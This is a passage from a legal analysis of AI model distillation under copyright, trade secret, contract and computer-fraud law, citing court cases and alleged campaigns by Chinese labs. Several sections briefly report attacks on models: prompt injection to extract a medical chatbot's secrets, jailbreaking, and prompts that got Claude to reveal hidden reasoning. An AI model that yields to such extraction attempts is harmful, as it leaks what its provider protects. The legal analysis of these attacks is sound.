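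The two courts considered different evidence and arguments, although The Decoder describes their rulings as directly contradictory. The Munich court knew that the model could output the lyrics. Getty relied on the copying that Stability did while making the model, so its argument didn't depend on finding photographs in the weights. A British court might decide differently about a model that could output the lyrics of whole songs.

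Neither ruling would make a student's weights a copy of its teacher. The Munich court looked for particular works that the model could be prompted to reproduce. If a student could reproduce the teacher's whole answer about the slow script, that court might find the answer fixed in the student's weights. But German copyright protects human creations, so the answer probably wouldn't be a protected work. More often, the student would give the same advice in different words, and the court would find no copy of the answer in its weights.

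The London court's reasoning helps a provider even less, because a student model's weights also hold learned patterns. British law might give the provider copyright in a computer-generated answer, but the provider would have to show that the student's weights contained that answer.

### When the teacher repeats someone else's words

These rulings matter more when the teacher's answer is a human author's work. Suppose a distiller asks a teacher for examples of songs about rain, and the teacher reproduces a songwriter's lyrics. The distiller saves the lyrics and trains the student on them repeatedly, until it can reproduce them too. The injured party is the songwriter, because the teacher's provider did not write the lyrics and has no copyright in them.

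In Munich, the songwriter could sue the distiller over the lyrics in the student model's weights, and on the court's reasoning it shouldn't matter that the student learned them from another model's outputs. The songwriter could also sue the provider, because the court held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics its model reproduced. In the United States, the obvious claim would be over the copy the distiller saved, and the distiller would have to argue fair use. Not knowing where the lyrics came from wouldn't excuse the distiller, because infringement doesn't require intent, but it might reduce the damages.

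A provider could sometimes sue as the owner of human-written text, as Thomson Reuters did. Developers pay people to write sample answers for fine-tuning. A teacher model may memorise some of these answers, and a distiller may then collect one that the teacher reproduces. The provider would have to match passages in the distiller's training file to its own records, and its claim would cover only those passages. Experiments would be needed to measure how much memorised text passes from the teacher to the student model.

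### Labs that rely on fair use themselves

The companies that complain about distillation have often been sued themselves for training their models on text without permission. Two federal judges in California ruled on whether such training was lawful within days of each other in June 2025, and both found for the AI company on that question.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, several authors sued over books that Anthropic had used to train Claude. Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative." He reached this result even though he assumed that the trained model retained compressed copies of the books. The authors didn't allege that Claude had given users infringing text. But he held that fair use did not cover Anthropic's permanent library of pirated copies, and in September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

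Judge Vince Chhabria was more sympathetic to authors in *Kadrey v. Meta*. According to Taylor Wessing, he called market harm "undoubtedly the single most important" factor and ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of it. He thought authors with better evidence could often win, because a model trained on their books could flood the market with competing ones. Taylor Wessing notes that he didn't analyse whether the model's weights were copies. The case continued on a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated books while downloading them.

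A lab that relies on Alsup's reasoning will find it awkward to accuse a distiller of copying. If a company can train on a novel without infringing, even when the weights hold a compressed copy, it's hard to see why training a student model on a chatbot's answers unlawfully copies the chatbot. In March 2026, Ross tried to use a lab's own words in a similar way. It told the appeals court that Anthropic's filings in a dispute with the US Defense Department confirmed that fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026).

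The Third Circuit's ruling, which doesn't bind the California courts, gives labs a way to hold both positions. They can argue that a model trained on novels has a different purpose from a novel, whereas a model trained on a rival's answers is a direct substitute for the rival. This distinction is real and consistent with *Bartz*, but it is harder to maintain against a newspaper whose readers now ask a chatbot for the news, or against a publisher of programming manuals. If a court ruled against a distiller because its product competed with its source, those publishers could use the same reasoning against the labs.

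## The view that distillation takes a secret investment

AI companies complain that a distiller secretly and cheaply obtains what took them years of work and a great deal of money to develop. They seldom complain that it has copied their sentences. Trade secret law fits this complaint better than copyright does, because it can protect methods and know-how and doesn't require a human author. But it protects information only while the owner keeps it secret, and mainly against people who get it improperly. Both conditions are in dispute because chatbot companies sell answers to the public.

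### The accusations

OpenAI's dispute with DeepSeek began in early 2025, after the Chinese company released R1, a model that rivalled the best American systems. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft investigated whether DeepSeek had obtained data without authorisation. In a memo to a US House committee on 12 February 2026, reported by The News, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work. According to Just Security, the memo alleged that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had used other companies' routers to hide where their requests came from.

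Google made a similar complaint the same day. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make its Gemini model write out its full reasoning in languages other than English. Google blamed private companies and researchers around the world for such attempts, and called distillation without permission a form of intellectual property theft. Yet it also said that they use "legitimate API access", the ordinary channel through which a customer's software sends requests, and if that access was legitimate, it is hard to identify which act was theft.

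Anthropic gave far more detail eleven days later. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of sending Claude over 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through proxy services that resell access. One such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers.

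| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | How Anthropic traced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; marks for answers, scored against set criteria; ways to answer politically sensitive questions without offending censors | Shared payment methods and synchronised timing; request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use, operating a computer, understanding images; later, reasoning traces | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
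| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use over many steps | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Metadata that traces requests to named staff is good evidence of who sent them, though outsiders can't check it because Anthropic holds the logs. It is weaker evidence of what happened to the replies. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, an analysis by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, points out that a company testing its own model against a rival's would also send large batches of structured questions and save the replies. A plaintiff would have to prove that the replies went into training.

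Anthropic has since alleged larger numbers. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, accuses seven Chinese labs. It attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Sokhansanj had argued that DeepSeek's original 150,000 exchanges might be no more than what every AI company does, but that argument is difficult to make about 12 million exchanges in two weeks. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved exchanges for training.

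On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). This campaign was far smaller. *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (Downing, 2026) puts it at 16,000 requests across 4,000 accounts, all aimed at hidden reasoning. OpenAI offered no hard evidence linking the campaign to Moonshot, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026).

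The accused companies have said little. None of the three labs Anthropic named in February had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the story. In June, Alibaba didn't answer a request for comment from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

In July, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build Kimi K3, China's Commerce Ministry replied that the charges lacked evidence and a legal basis, and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* gives the text in English. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that some independent researchers also saw no evidence against Kimi K3. In September, the ministry called distillation a neutral,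 commonly used technique, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

Distillation is common. Elon Musk admitted in court this year that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate in itself, but defines illicit distillation as an "industrial-scale, covert campaign" to extract and replicate a model's capabilities without authorisation. The ministry's reply doesn't address the false accounts.

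### From a trained model to a trade secret

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily work it out, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It's unlawful to acquire such information by means one knows, or has reason to know, are improper. Applied to distillation, the argument runs as follows:

1. Everything a model has learned in training, taken as a whole, is information.
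2. That information is valuable because rivals don't have it.
3. The owner keeps it secret by holding the weights on its own servers and releasing only one answer at a time.
4. A student trained on enough answers acquires a substantial part of it.
5. The distiller knowingly got those answers by improper means, such as false names and stolen credentials.

Steps 2 and 3 are easy to defend for the weights, which Beck Reed Riden thinks qualify comfortably. Step 5 also looks sound if the facts are as Anthropic describes them. *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, from the newsletter Legal Layer, relies on electronic espionage and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, two of the improper means listed in the Act. The Act also lists misrepresentation, which more directly fits opening an account under a false name.

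Steps 1 and 4 are the problem, because strengthening one weakens the other. If the secret is the set of numbers in the weights, it is plainly secret, but the student has different numbers. If the secret is what the model can do, the student may well have acquired much of it, but the owner shows it to every customer. Legal Layer tries a definition between these two, the model's learned behaviour together with the weights that encode it, while accepting that no court protects a competitor's "general ability to be good at something". The secret must therefore be more specific than skill at coding and less specific than a file. A judge would want the owner to identify it exactly, and SAS lost its copyright case in Texas because it wouldn't identify what was left to protect.

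Spending money doesn't make information secret, however large the investment. In trade secret law, effort is at most evidence that the information is valuable and hard to work out, and the Supreme Court rejected effort as a basis for copyright in *Feist*. Beck Reed Riden contrasts a reported $2 billion for developing OpenAI's GPT-5 with about $6 million for R1, but the comparison is lopsided because the lower figure covers only the extra computing for training.

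### Forty-three million insurance quotes

The best precedent for the labs is *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife compiled a database of life-insurance rates and let the public request quotes from it online. Its competitors used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days. No individual quote was secret, but in 2020 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that collecting them on this scale could amount to misappropriating the database. The court reasoned that Compulife had given the public permission to look up quotes by hand, but "a robot can collect more quotes than any human practicably could". It sent the case back to the trial court, which found the defendants liable, and the appeals court affirmed in 2024.

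The court borrowed part of its reasoning from *E.I. duPont v. Christopher* (1970), in which photographers flew over a chemical plant under construction. The flight broke no law, but the court in that case held that photographing the exposed process from the air was an improper way to learn it. DuPont didn't have to put a roof over an unfinished factory to show that it had taken reasonable care. By the same reasoning, an AI company would have to take reasonable precautions against extraction but wouldn't have to make it impossible.

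Sokhansanj thinks *Compulife* doesn't extend to distillation, because it concerned a proprietary database and allegations of copied code. Legal Layer is more hopeful for the labs but concedes that the main difference is that the bot rebuilt Compulife's database record by record, whereas a distiller infers how a model behaves from samples. A model's answer doesn't contain a piece of its weights the way an insurance quote contains a piece of the database.

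This objection is weaker if the model is its mapping from inputs to outputs instead of its weights, because each answer is then an entry in the mapping, much like one of Compulife's quotes. The analogy still isn't exact, because the mapping is endless and the student model has to fill in almost all of it by generalising, while Compulife's competitors had the actual quotes.

Another difference matters more to the court's remark about robots. Compulife's website offered quotes to people, so a bot exceeded the permission that the site implied. AI companies sell API access so that software can send requests in bulk, and they charge by the amount of text. A customer who sends a million requests is using the service in a way the seller anticipated. The labs would do better to rely on the false identities and on the contract, which restricts what customers may do with outputs.

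Scale also can't support every trade secret claim. Alibaba's alleged campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, far more than any staff could type. OpenAI's complaint against Moonshot involves 16,000 requests, which twenty people could send in eight days if each sent a hundred a day. If that campaign took a trade secret, it did so because of what the requests were designed to obtain.

### Working backwards from a product

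The Act says that reverse engineering is not an improper means, and the Supreme Court had already described it as fair and honest in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974). In that case, Harshaw Chemical, a division of Kewanee, had spent over $1 million between 1949 and 1966 learning to grow a 17-inch crystal used to detect radiation. Several employees who had signed confidentiality agreements left and joined Bicron, which grew a crystal of that size within a year of its founding. The Court let Ohio's trade secret law protect Harshaw. But if Bicron had bought a crystal and worked out from it how to grow another, Harshaw would have had no claim, however much it had spent.

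A distiller can argue that it is reverse engineering the model, since it pays for answers, studies them, and builds something that behaves similarly. Legal Layer replies that reverse engineering protects someone who owns a product outright, and that an API customer never possesses the model. This is true but doesn't settle much, because the customer does possess the answers, and the student learns from them. No one has shown that Congress meant to protect people who dismantle a machine but not people who observe a service. An honest customer with an account in its own name has a respectable defence. A lab that uses stolen payment cards is in a worse position, because the Act's exception covers "reverse engineering" and other *lawful* means of acquisition, and fraud isn't lawful.

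In *OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical*, filed in Massachusetts on 26 February 2025, OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway, a Canadian company, had extracted trade secrets from OpenEvidence's medical chatbot to build a competing system. Pathway had allegedly used a prompt injection attack, a request worded to make a model depart from its instructions. The public could ask the chatbot two questions a week, while licensed professionals got unlimited use after giving a licence number and accepting the terms. Camilla Hrdy, writing for RIIPL, expected the claim to look very strong at first. She asked whether courts would treat strategic prompting like taking apart a purchased product or like flying over an unfinished plant.

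The answer may differ between prompt injection and ordinary distillation, because prompt injection targets something the provider doesn't mean to show anyone, while most distillation collects answers the provider is happy to sell. So even a clear win for OpenEvidence on the trade-secret claim wouldn't establish that collecting ordinary answers is misappropriation. Sokhansanj mentions a suit over jailbreaking, a related technique, that settled before any court reached the merits.

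### Reasoning that no customer was meant to see

Even Sokhansanj accepted that the legal position would change if distillers could obtain full reasoning traces, and Anthropic now says some have. According to its September account, Moonshot and DeepSeek got Claude to write out reasoning that the interface was supposed to withhold, and both built systems to turn the results into training data.

If that's right, the traces fit the trade-secret theory much better than answers do. Customers see at most a summary, so the argument that anyone with an account could get the same information fails. Anthropic encrypts the reasoning and bans accounts that try to extract it, which are reasonable measures by any standard. The distiller also acquires the trace word for word, so a court needn't decide how much of the teacher's weights a student has absorbed. The court also wouldn't need a large number of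 requests to find the acquisition improper, and OpenAI's 16,000 might be enough.

The claim has weak points. Information that others can readily work out doesn't qualify, and many traces work through ordinary problems by ordinary steps. A competent programmer could reproduce the reasoning about a slow script in a few minutes. A provider would need to show that the traces, at least in bulk, reveal something less obvious, such as how its model plans a long task or recovers from a failed attempt. It's also odd to call something a company's secret when nobody there knew it before the distiller's prompt produced it, although the definition doesn't require the owner to have read its own information.

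### Skill that an employee may take along

People who defend distillation sometimes compare the student to an employee who changes jobs. An employee can't take a former employer's secrets to a new one, but may take general skill, knowledge and experience, even if the old employer paid for the training. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court applied this principle broadly in *Wexler v. Greenberg* (1960). Greenberg was the chief chemist at a company that made cleaning products, where he analysed competitors' products and developed formulas. He left for one of the company's customers, which began making similar products with his help. The court refused to stop him from using the formulas, because they came from his own technical skill and the employer had not confided them to him.

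The comparison helps the distiller on one point, because the law doesn't treat competence as property, even when someone else paid to develop it. The skill a student model gains at debugging after training on a million answers seems more like a chemist's ten years of experience than a stolen formula.

But courts adopted the rule largely for the employee's sake. A chemist needs to earn a living and can't set aside everything he learned at his last job. A student model doesn't need to earn a living, and its developer could have trained it on something else. The employee also learned openly, with the employer's consent. I think the rule is better used to sort what was taken into free and protected knowledge than to excuse the taking. General coding skill would be free, but an unpublished procedure that a teacher model follows only in its hidden reasoning might not be.

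### Buyers and downloaders

Trade secret liability can extend to people who never queried the teacher. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of Claude exchanges from data vendors, which got them from services that logged their users' conversations. SenseTime would be liable for acquiring a secret this way only if it knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained it improperly. After the publicity of February 2026, an AI lab that buys a large number of Claude transcripts will find it hard to claim that it never considered whether they were improperly obtained.

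A startup that downloads an open-weight student and builds a product on it has a better excuse. Beck Reed Riden asks when such a company would have to investigate where the model came from, and finds no obvious answer. Legal Layer warns that the risk of liability can pass down the chain, but admits that proving knowledge would be very hard once someone has cleaned, mixed and repackaged the data. Once anyone can download the student, whatever it learned is no longer much of a secret, and the original model's owner may be left with only a claim for damages against whoever first took it.

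### Reaping without sowing

OpenAI's phrase about free-riding belongs to an older body of law. In *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), one news agency took another's war reports from noticeboards and early editions and sold them to its own newspapers. Copyright didn't cover the facts in the reports, and they were hardly secret, since newspapers had printed them. The US Supreme Court still ruled against the agency that copied them, accusing it of trying "to reap where it has not sown".

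This doctrine closely fits the labs' grievance and avoids the problem of secrecy, but little of it survives. In *NBA v. Motorola* (1997), the Second Circuit limited it to time-sensitive information that a direct competitor takes by free-riding, and only where the practice threatens to destroy the incentive to produce the information at all. Federal copyright law usually overrides state claims that go further. MiniMax's alleged switch to a new Claude model within a day somewhat resembles the rapid copying of news. But AI companies have kept investing heavily despite two years of complaints about distillation, so it would be hard to persuade a court that distillation threatens to destroy their incentive to build models.

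Chinese law may be more useful in principle. Since its 2025 revision, China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law has forbidden a business to use fraud or get around technical controls to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms the other business and disrupts competition. A claim under it would focus on the fake accounts and wouldn't require a secret. It is less clear whether answers generated on request count as data that the provider "holds", and Anthropic would have to explain how it lost business in a country where it doesn't offer Claude.

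### The secret part of an answer

Almost nothing in the invented answer about the slow script is secret. Facts like the one about lists and sets wouldn't support a trade secret claim, however many there were, unless the provider had compiled them into something unpublished. The question about deleting the file shows a habit that any customer could notice by asking for similar help a few times. The company's internal guidelines for that habit could be a trade secret, but a distiller doesn't need them. The refusal is even more public, and the labs complain that distillers leave the safeguards behind, not that they want to copy the refusal.

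The theory fits skill best, and skill is also what the labs say their rivals were after. A single answer about timing functions reveals nothing that a good programmer doesn't know. The provider has a stronger claim to the hidden reasoning behind many thousands of answers, which may show how the teacher model chooses among methods when a problem is hard. A rival that tricks the model into revealing that reasoning has taken something the provider kept secret, but one that buys the finished answers under its own name probably hasn't, though it may well have broken its contract.

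## The view that the wrong is a broken promise

On this view, a company that distils a rival's model does wrong by breaking the conditions it accepted for access, even if it takes nothing the rival owns. To get an account, the company agrees to the provider's terms of service, which usually forbid training a competing model on the answers. The provider therefore doesn't need to show that its answers had a human author or contained a secret. Sokhansanj rejects the language of theft but agrees that policy should concentrate on illegitimate access. Sokhansanj adds that the concept of theft would have no limit if it covered every breach of terms.

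### What the contracts forbid

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which govern ChatGPT, and its *Europe Terms of Use* both forbid customers to extract output automatically or use it to "develop models that compete with OpenAI". Businesses that connect their own software to the models sign a different contract, which can't ban automated requests because customers pay to send them. OpenAI's May 2025 version of this contract instead bans model extraction, trading in account keys, and collecting data in ways the service doesn't permit.

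The main clause in Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbids customers to "access the Services to build a competing product or service", which includes training competing models. ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' contract terms, shows that the clause also forbids helping anyone else to do this. An archived version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* bans developing competing products, "including to develop or train any" AI model. This could mean only competing models, or it could treat all model training as competition.

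Companies that release open-weight models have become more willing to let developers train other models on their outputs. According to Legal Layer, Meta's licence for Llama 3 prohibited this, but from Llama 3.1 onwards Meta has allowed it if the new model's name starts with "Llama". Google dropped its restrictions when it released Gemma 4 under a standard open-source licence.

| Provider and contract | Forbids | Allows |
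|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Competing models; automated extraction | Other lawful uses of output |
| OpenAI, business (2025) | Competing models; model extraction; trading keys | Fine-tuning OpenAI's own models; models that sort or classify data, if the customer doesn't distribute them |
| Anthropic, commercial | Competing products and models; helping others build them | Anything Anthropic expressly approves |
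| Anthropic, consumer | Competing products, perhaps all model training; scraping | Uses outside those bans |
| Google, Gemini API (2025) | Models that compete with the service | Training that doesn't compete |
| Google, general terms (2024) | Developing any machine-learning model from AI-generated content | Uses other than model development |
| Google, Gemma 1 to 3 | Distilled models that escape Google's terms | Distillation under those terms |
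| xAI | Competing models | Uses that don't compete |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 onwards | Releasing a distilled model without "Llama" in its name | Distillation |
| DeepSeek (2025) | No general ban on distillation | Training other models, with distillation named as an example |

Neither OpenAI's contracts nor Anthropic's clauses define "compete". A hospital that trains a small model to sort its own messages fits OpenAI's exception for classifiers. The position is less clear for a startup that trains a model to find slow code and sells it. ChatGPT can also do this, so the startup's product competes with part of ChatGPT, though not with its other uses. The more tasks a general assistant can do, the more businesses its no-compete clause might cover.

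### People who never accepted the terms

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, make the fullest case against relying on these clauses. They accept that a provider can easily form a contract, since US courts generally enforce terms when a customer clicks to accept them, and often when a sign-in page displays a clear link to them. They mainly object that providers probably have no copyright in their models' weights or outputs, so there may be nothing to license, and copyright law may override a contract that tries to provide the same protection. They add that even an enforceable contract, unlike copyright, binds only the people who agree to it.

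ShareGPT began in late 2022 as a browser extension that let people publish their ChatGPT conversations. In March 2023, researchers trained Vicuna, a chatbot based on Meta's LLaMA, on about 70,000 of these conversations. The people who posted them had accepted OpenAI's terms, but they were sharing chats rather than building a rival. A developer who collected the chats from ShareGPT's site had not promised OpenAI anything about them.

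Even for a developer with an OpenAI account, the business contract's ban on using "Output" to build a competing model seems not to cover conversations that strangers have published. The contract defines "Output" as what the service returns for the customer's own input, and says that answers generated for other users don't count as the customer's. Anthropic's wording has a similar gap, because someone who downloads a file of Claude's answers hasn't accessed Claude to get them.

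Google tried to close this gap in the older Gemma licence. According to Legal Layer, the licence let people publish Gemma's outputs freely, but treated any model trained on them to imitate Gemma as a "Model Derivative" subject to Google's terms. A developer who found those outputs in an openly licensed dataset could fairly object that it had never agreed to those terms. Henderson and Lemley say that courts disfavour restrictions that follow a thing to later owners. The two also doubt that model outputs are property to which such a restriction could attach.

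A proxy service that resells Claude's answers to a competing lab probably breaches Anthropic's ban on helping others do what its terms prohibit. Anthropic could sue the service, but the service might be a small company with few assets. To hold the lab to the contract, Anthropic would need to show that the lab had agreed to the terms itself, or that the service had opened the accounts as the lab's agent. A lab that directed the whole operation would have trouble denying that the service was its agent, but a lab that bought a finished dataset might not.

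### When copyright law overrides the contract

The US Copyright Act prevents states from creating rights equivalent to copyright, a rule called preemption. State law governs contracts, so a distiller can argue that a contractual ban on reusing uncopyrightable answers creates such a right and is therefore preempted.

The best-known case against that argument is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), which many courts follow. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling telephone listings, which it sold on discs under a licence that limited some buyers to non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the discs and resold the listings online. After *Feist*, copyright was unlikely to protect the listings, but the Seventh Circuit enforced the licence. It reasoned that a contract affects only its parties, so it isn't equivalent to a right against the world.

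The Second Circuit took a different approach in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius publishes song lyrics that its users transcribe, and it accused Google of displaying its transcriptions in search results. It had varied the apostrophes in some lyrics to spell "red handed" in Morse code, and the pattern appeared in Google's results. Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms of service. The court held that copyright law preempted the claim because Genius was trying to control copying. The ruling was a summary order, which doesn't bind later panels.

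Judge Alsup, who later decided *Bartz*, went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). Bright Data collected public posts from X and sold them. X held only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts, so it relied on its terms of service. Alsup dismissed its claims over the scraping and sale of data. He found that X was claiming a right to exclude others that its users hadn't given it, that its terms would override the public's right of fair use, and that it was trying to control material Congress had left free to use. He later allowed a revised claim that the scraping had harmed X's servers.

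Henderson and Lemley call *Genius* "almost exactly the same scenario as knowledge distillation" and think all three of Alsup's reasons apply to AI companies. A provider that disclaims ownership of its model's answers still tries to control what people build from them. It also relies on fair use when it trains on other people's text, then uses a contract to deny its customers the same defence.

The best reply is that a provider sells conditional access to a service. Legal Layer cites *ProCD* and *Bowers v. Baystate*, in which the Federal Circuit enforced a contractual ban on reverse engineering, and argues that a customer who accepted a condition can't ignore it. A factual difference also favours the labs. Anyone could read the lyrics on Genius and the posts on X, whereas a chatbot's answer about a slow script doesn't exist until a customer asks for it, so enforcing the terms against that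 customer doesn't take any existing text away from the public.

The gap that ShareGPT exposed helps the labs here, because if strangers can use published answers freely, the clause gives the provider much less than a copyright would. Alsup answered that standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people come close to binding the whole world. That is a good point about a social network whose terms purport to cover everyone who reads it, but it is less persuasive when applied to a company that opened a business account, had lawyers, and could have used an open-weight model instead.

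The wording of the terms may also matter. Anthropic's ban on accessing the service to build a rival looks less like a ban on copying than OpenAI's ban on using output. It would also clearly cover a distiller that only uses the teacher to grade the student's own drafts. The contract claim against a direct customer seems sound in courts that follow *ProCD*. It is less certain in San Francisco, where most US customers' court claims must be brought under OpenAI's standard terms, because Alsup sat there and the appeals court's position is unclear.

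### The price of a breach

Contract damages are supposed to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. A distiller that kept its promise would have bought fewer answers from the AI company, so the company has earned money from the breach and has to prove a larger loss elsewhere, such as customers who left for the student model. It would then have to distinguish customers who left because of what the student learned from the company's answers from those who left because the student was cheap or open-weight.

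SAS, which couldn't win on copyright, won a claim that World Programming had broken the licence for SAS's Learning Edition, in the same case that led to the $79 million award. But World Programming had built a direct replacement for one product, so the harm to SAS was easier to trace than harm to a developer would be in a market with a dozen similar chatbots.

OpenAI's business contract may limit what the company can recover. The contract allows claims for lost profits when a customer breaks the usage restrictions, but caps each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A customer that had paid $40,000 and honestly misjudged what "compete" meant would owe at most $40,000. The cap doesn't apply to wilful misconduct, so a customer that used false names to get around the restrictions would probably lose the cap's protection.

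Both of OpenAI's main contracts also require private arbitration for most disputes, although they let OpenAI go to court for an order to stop abuse of its services. An arbitrator's award wouldn't settle the law for anyone else. Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that AI companies had suspended accounts but had never sought damages or a court order under these terms. They suspect the companies have reason to hold back, because winning such a case would strengthen the contract claims of every website the winning company had scraped, and losing would help establish that copyright law overrides terms like these.

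### False accounts and evaded bans

Breaking a contract is not normally a crime. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. For years some courts applied it to anyone who broke a website's rules. The Supreme Court ended most of that in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his own valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The Court held that he hadn't exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use that database, even though his purpose was forbidden. By the same reasoning, a company that distils a model through its own open account doesn't violate the CFAA, even if it has broken a promise.

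In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), hiQ had scraped public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit thought this probably didn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, because anyone could view the profiles without logging in. But the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by having contractors use fake accounts, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it. An ordinary distiller is in roughly the same position, with a strong defence to a hacking claim but a weak one to a contract claim.

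A chatbot provider does require a login, which helps its case once the distiller's access has ended. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), decided before *Van Buren*, the Ninth Circuit held that a company violated the CFAA by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook had formally warned it and blocked its IP addresses. Sokhansanj points to *United States v. Cuomo*, in which the Second Circuit upheld convictions of people who extracted protected records from a public state website with other people's credentials. These cases suggest that a lab commits computer misuse if it logs in with stolen credentials, and perhaps if it opens new accounts after the provider has banned it.

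The 24,000 accounts that Anthropic describes may include several kinds of conduct. An account opened under an invented name is harder to classify than one entered with a stolen password, because the provider did grant access, though under a false identity. A lab that had never been banned could argue that it lied about its identity but stayed within the access it was given. Clever prompts are a weaker basis for a CFAA claim. Henderson and Lemley doubt that coaxing a model into an answer its developer wanted to block counts as hacking, because the user only asks questions.

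Fraud law fits the false names more directly. A customer who lies about its identity or location to get a contract may be liable for the lie, as World Programming was. Federal prosecutors could also charge wire fraud. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors needn't show that the defendant meant to cause a financial loss, so a distiller couldn't defend itself just by saying it paid full price. Prosecutors would still have to show that the distiller sought money or property, and it is unclear whether a chatbot's answers are property.

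### A rule that the industry breaks

Elon Musk admitted under oath, at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in spring 2026, that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models. He added that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies", in testimony that Sokhansanj quotes. The admission about xAI is good evidence because it was against Musk's own interest. The remark about other companies is weaker evidence, since Musk was suing OpenAI at the time and had a reason to present xAI's conduct as normal. He also didn't say whether those companies used open-weight models, their own accounts or disguised accounts.

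xAI's terms, according to Legal Layer, contain the same ban on building competing models. A company that has broken a rival's clause can still enforce its own, and OpenAI's terms say that failing to enforce a provision doesn't waive it. But widespread breach affects how seriously people take the promise. If most labs accept a condition that they expect each other to ignore, then singling out Chinese labs for breaking it looks selective, unless the complaint is about false identities and scale.

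### Promises not to compete

Some critics think nobody should have to keep this promise. In the United States, a company can usually refuse to deal with a rival, but Henderson and Lemley argue that courts are warier when a company offers to deal with others only if they don't compete. They cite *Crowder v. LinkedIn*, in which a judge let a lawsuit proceed that accused LinkedIn of giving better data access to companies that agreed not to compete with it. California law, which governs OpenAI's standard US contracts, is unusually strict about agreements that restrain trade. It voids most non-compete clauses for employees, but when the agreement is between businesses, California courts weigh the restraint's benefits against its harm to competition.

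A provider could defend its clause under that test. Without the clause, the provider might hide more of what its models produce, charge more, or refuse to serve developers at all, which would hurt many customers to benefit a few rivals. The clause also leaves rivals free to build models in other ways. This defence is weaker when all the leading closed models have similar clauses, and when the clause is so broad that it covers products no customer would treat as a substitute for the provider's model.

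European objections draw on several laws, most of which apply poorly to distillation. Jenkins (2026), in *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, finds it debatable whether Anthropic's clauses would count as unfair contract terms, and the EU's directive on unfair terms protects consumers, not rival AI companies. Jenkins's stronger complaint is that Anthropic's restrictions limit interoperability by making it harder for developers to use several companies' models through one independent tool. The UK competition authority's guidance on AI models and Article 6(7) of the EU's Digital Markets Act both address that concern, but the Act applies only to companies that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers. General EU competition law could apply to a dominant provider that used its terms to exclude rivals, but someone would first have to prove dominance in a market with several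 strong competitors.

Whether a licence's restrictions are enforceable can depend on the country, as the SAS dispute shows. EU law voids contract terms that stop the lawful user of a program from observing and testing it to learn the ideas behind it, and English courts applied that rule to World Programming's licence. In America, SAS enforced the same licence. Distillers in Europe couldn't be sure that the EU rule would protect them, since a chatbot's customer has no copy of the program. The EU's trade secrets directive also allows contracts to restrict reverse engineering.

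*The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) proposes voiding problematic terms in AI contracts and penalising companies that use many unenforceable ones. A penalty would address a problem that court rulings don't. A startup may obey a doubtful clause for years because it can't afford to find out whether it is valid, while a large lab with good lawyers takes the risk of breaking it.

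### Four ways to get the same answers

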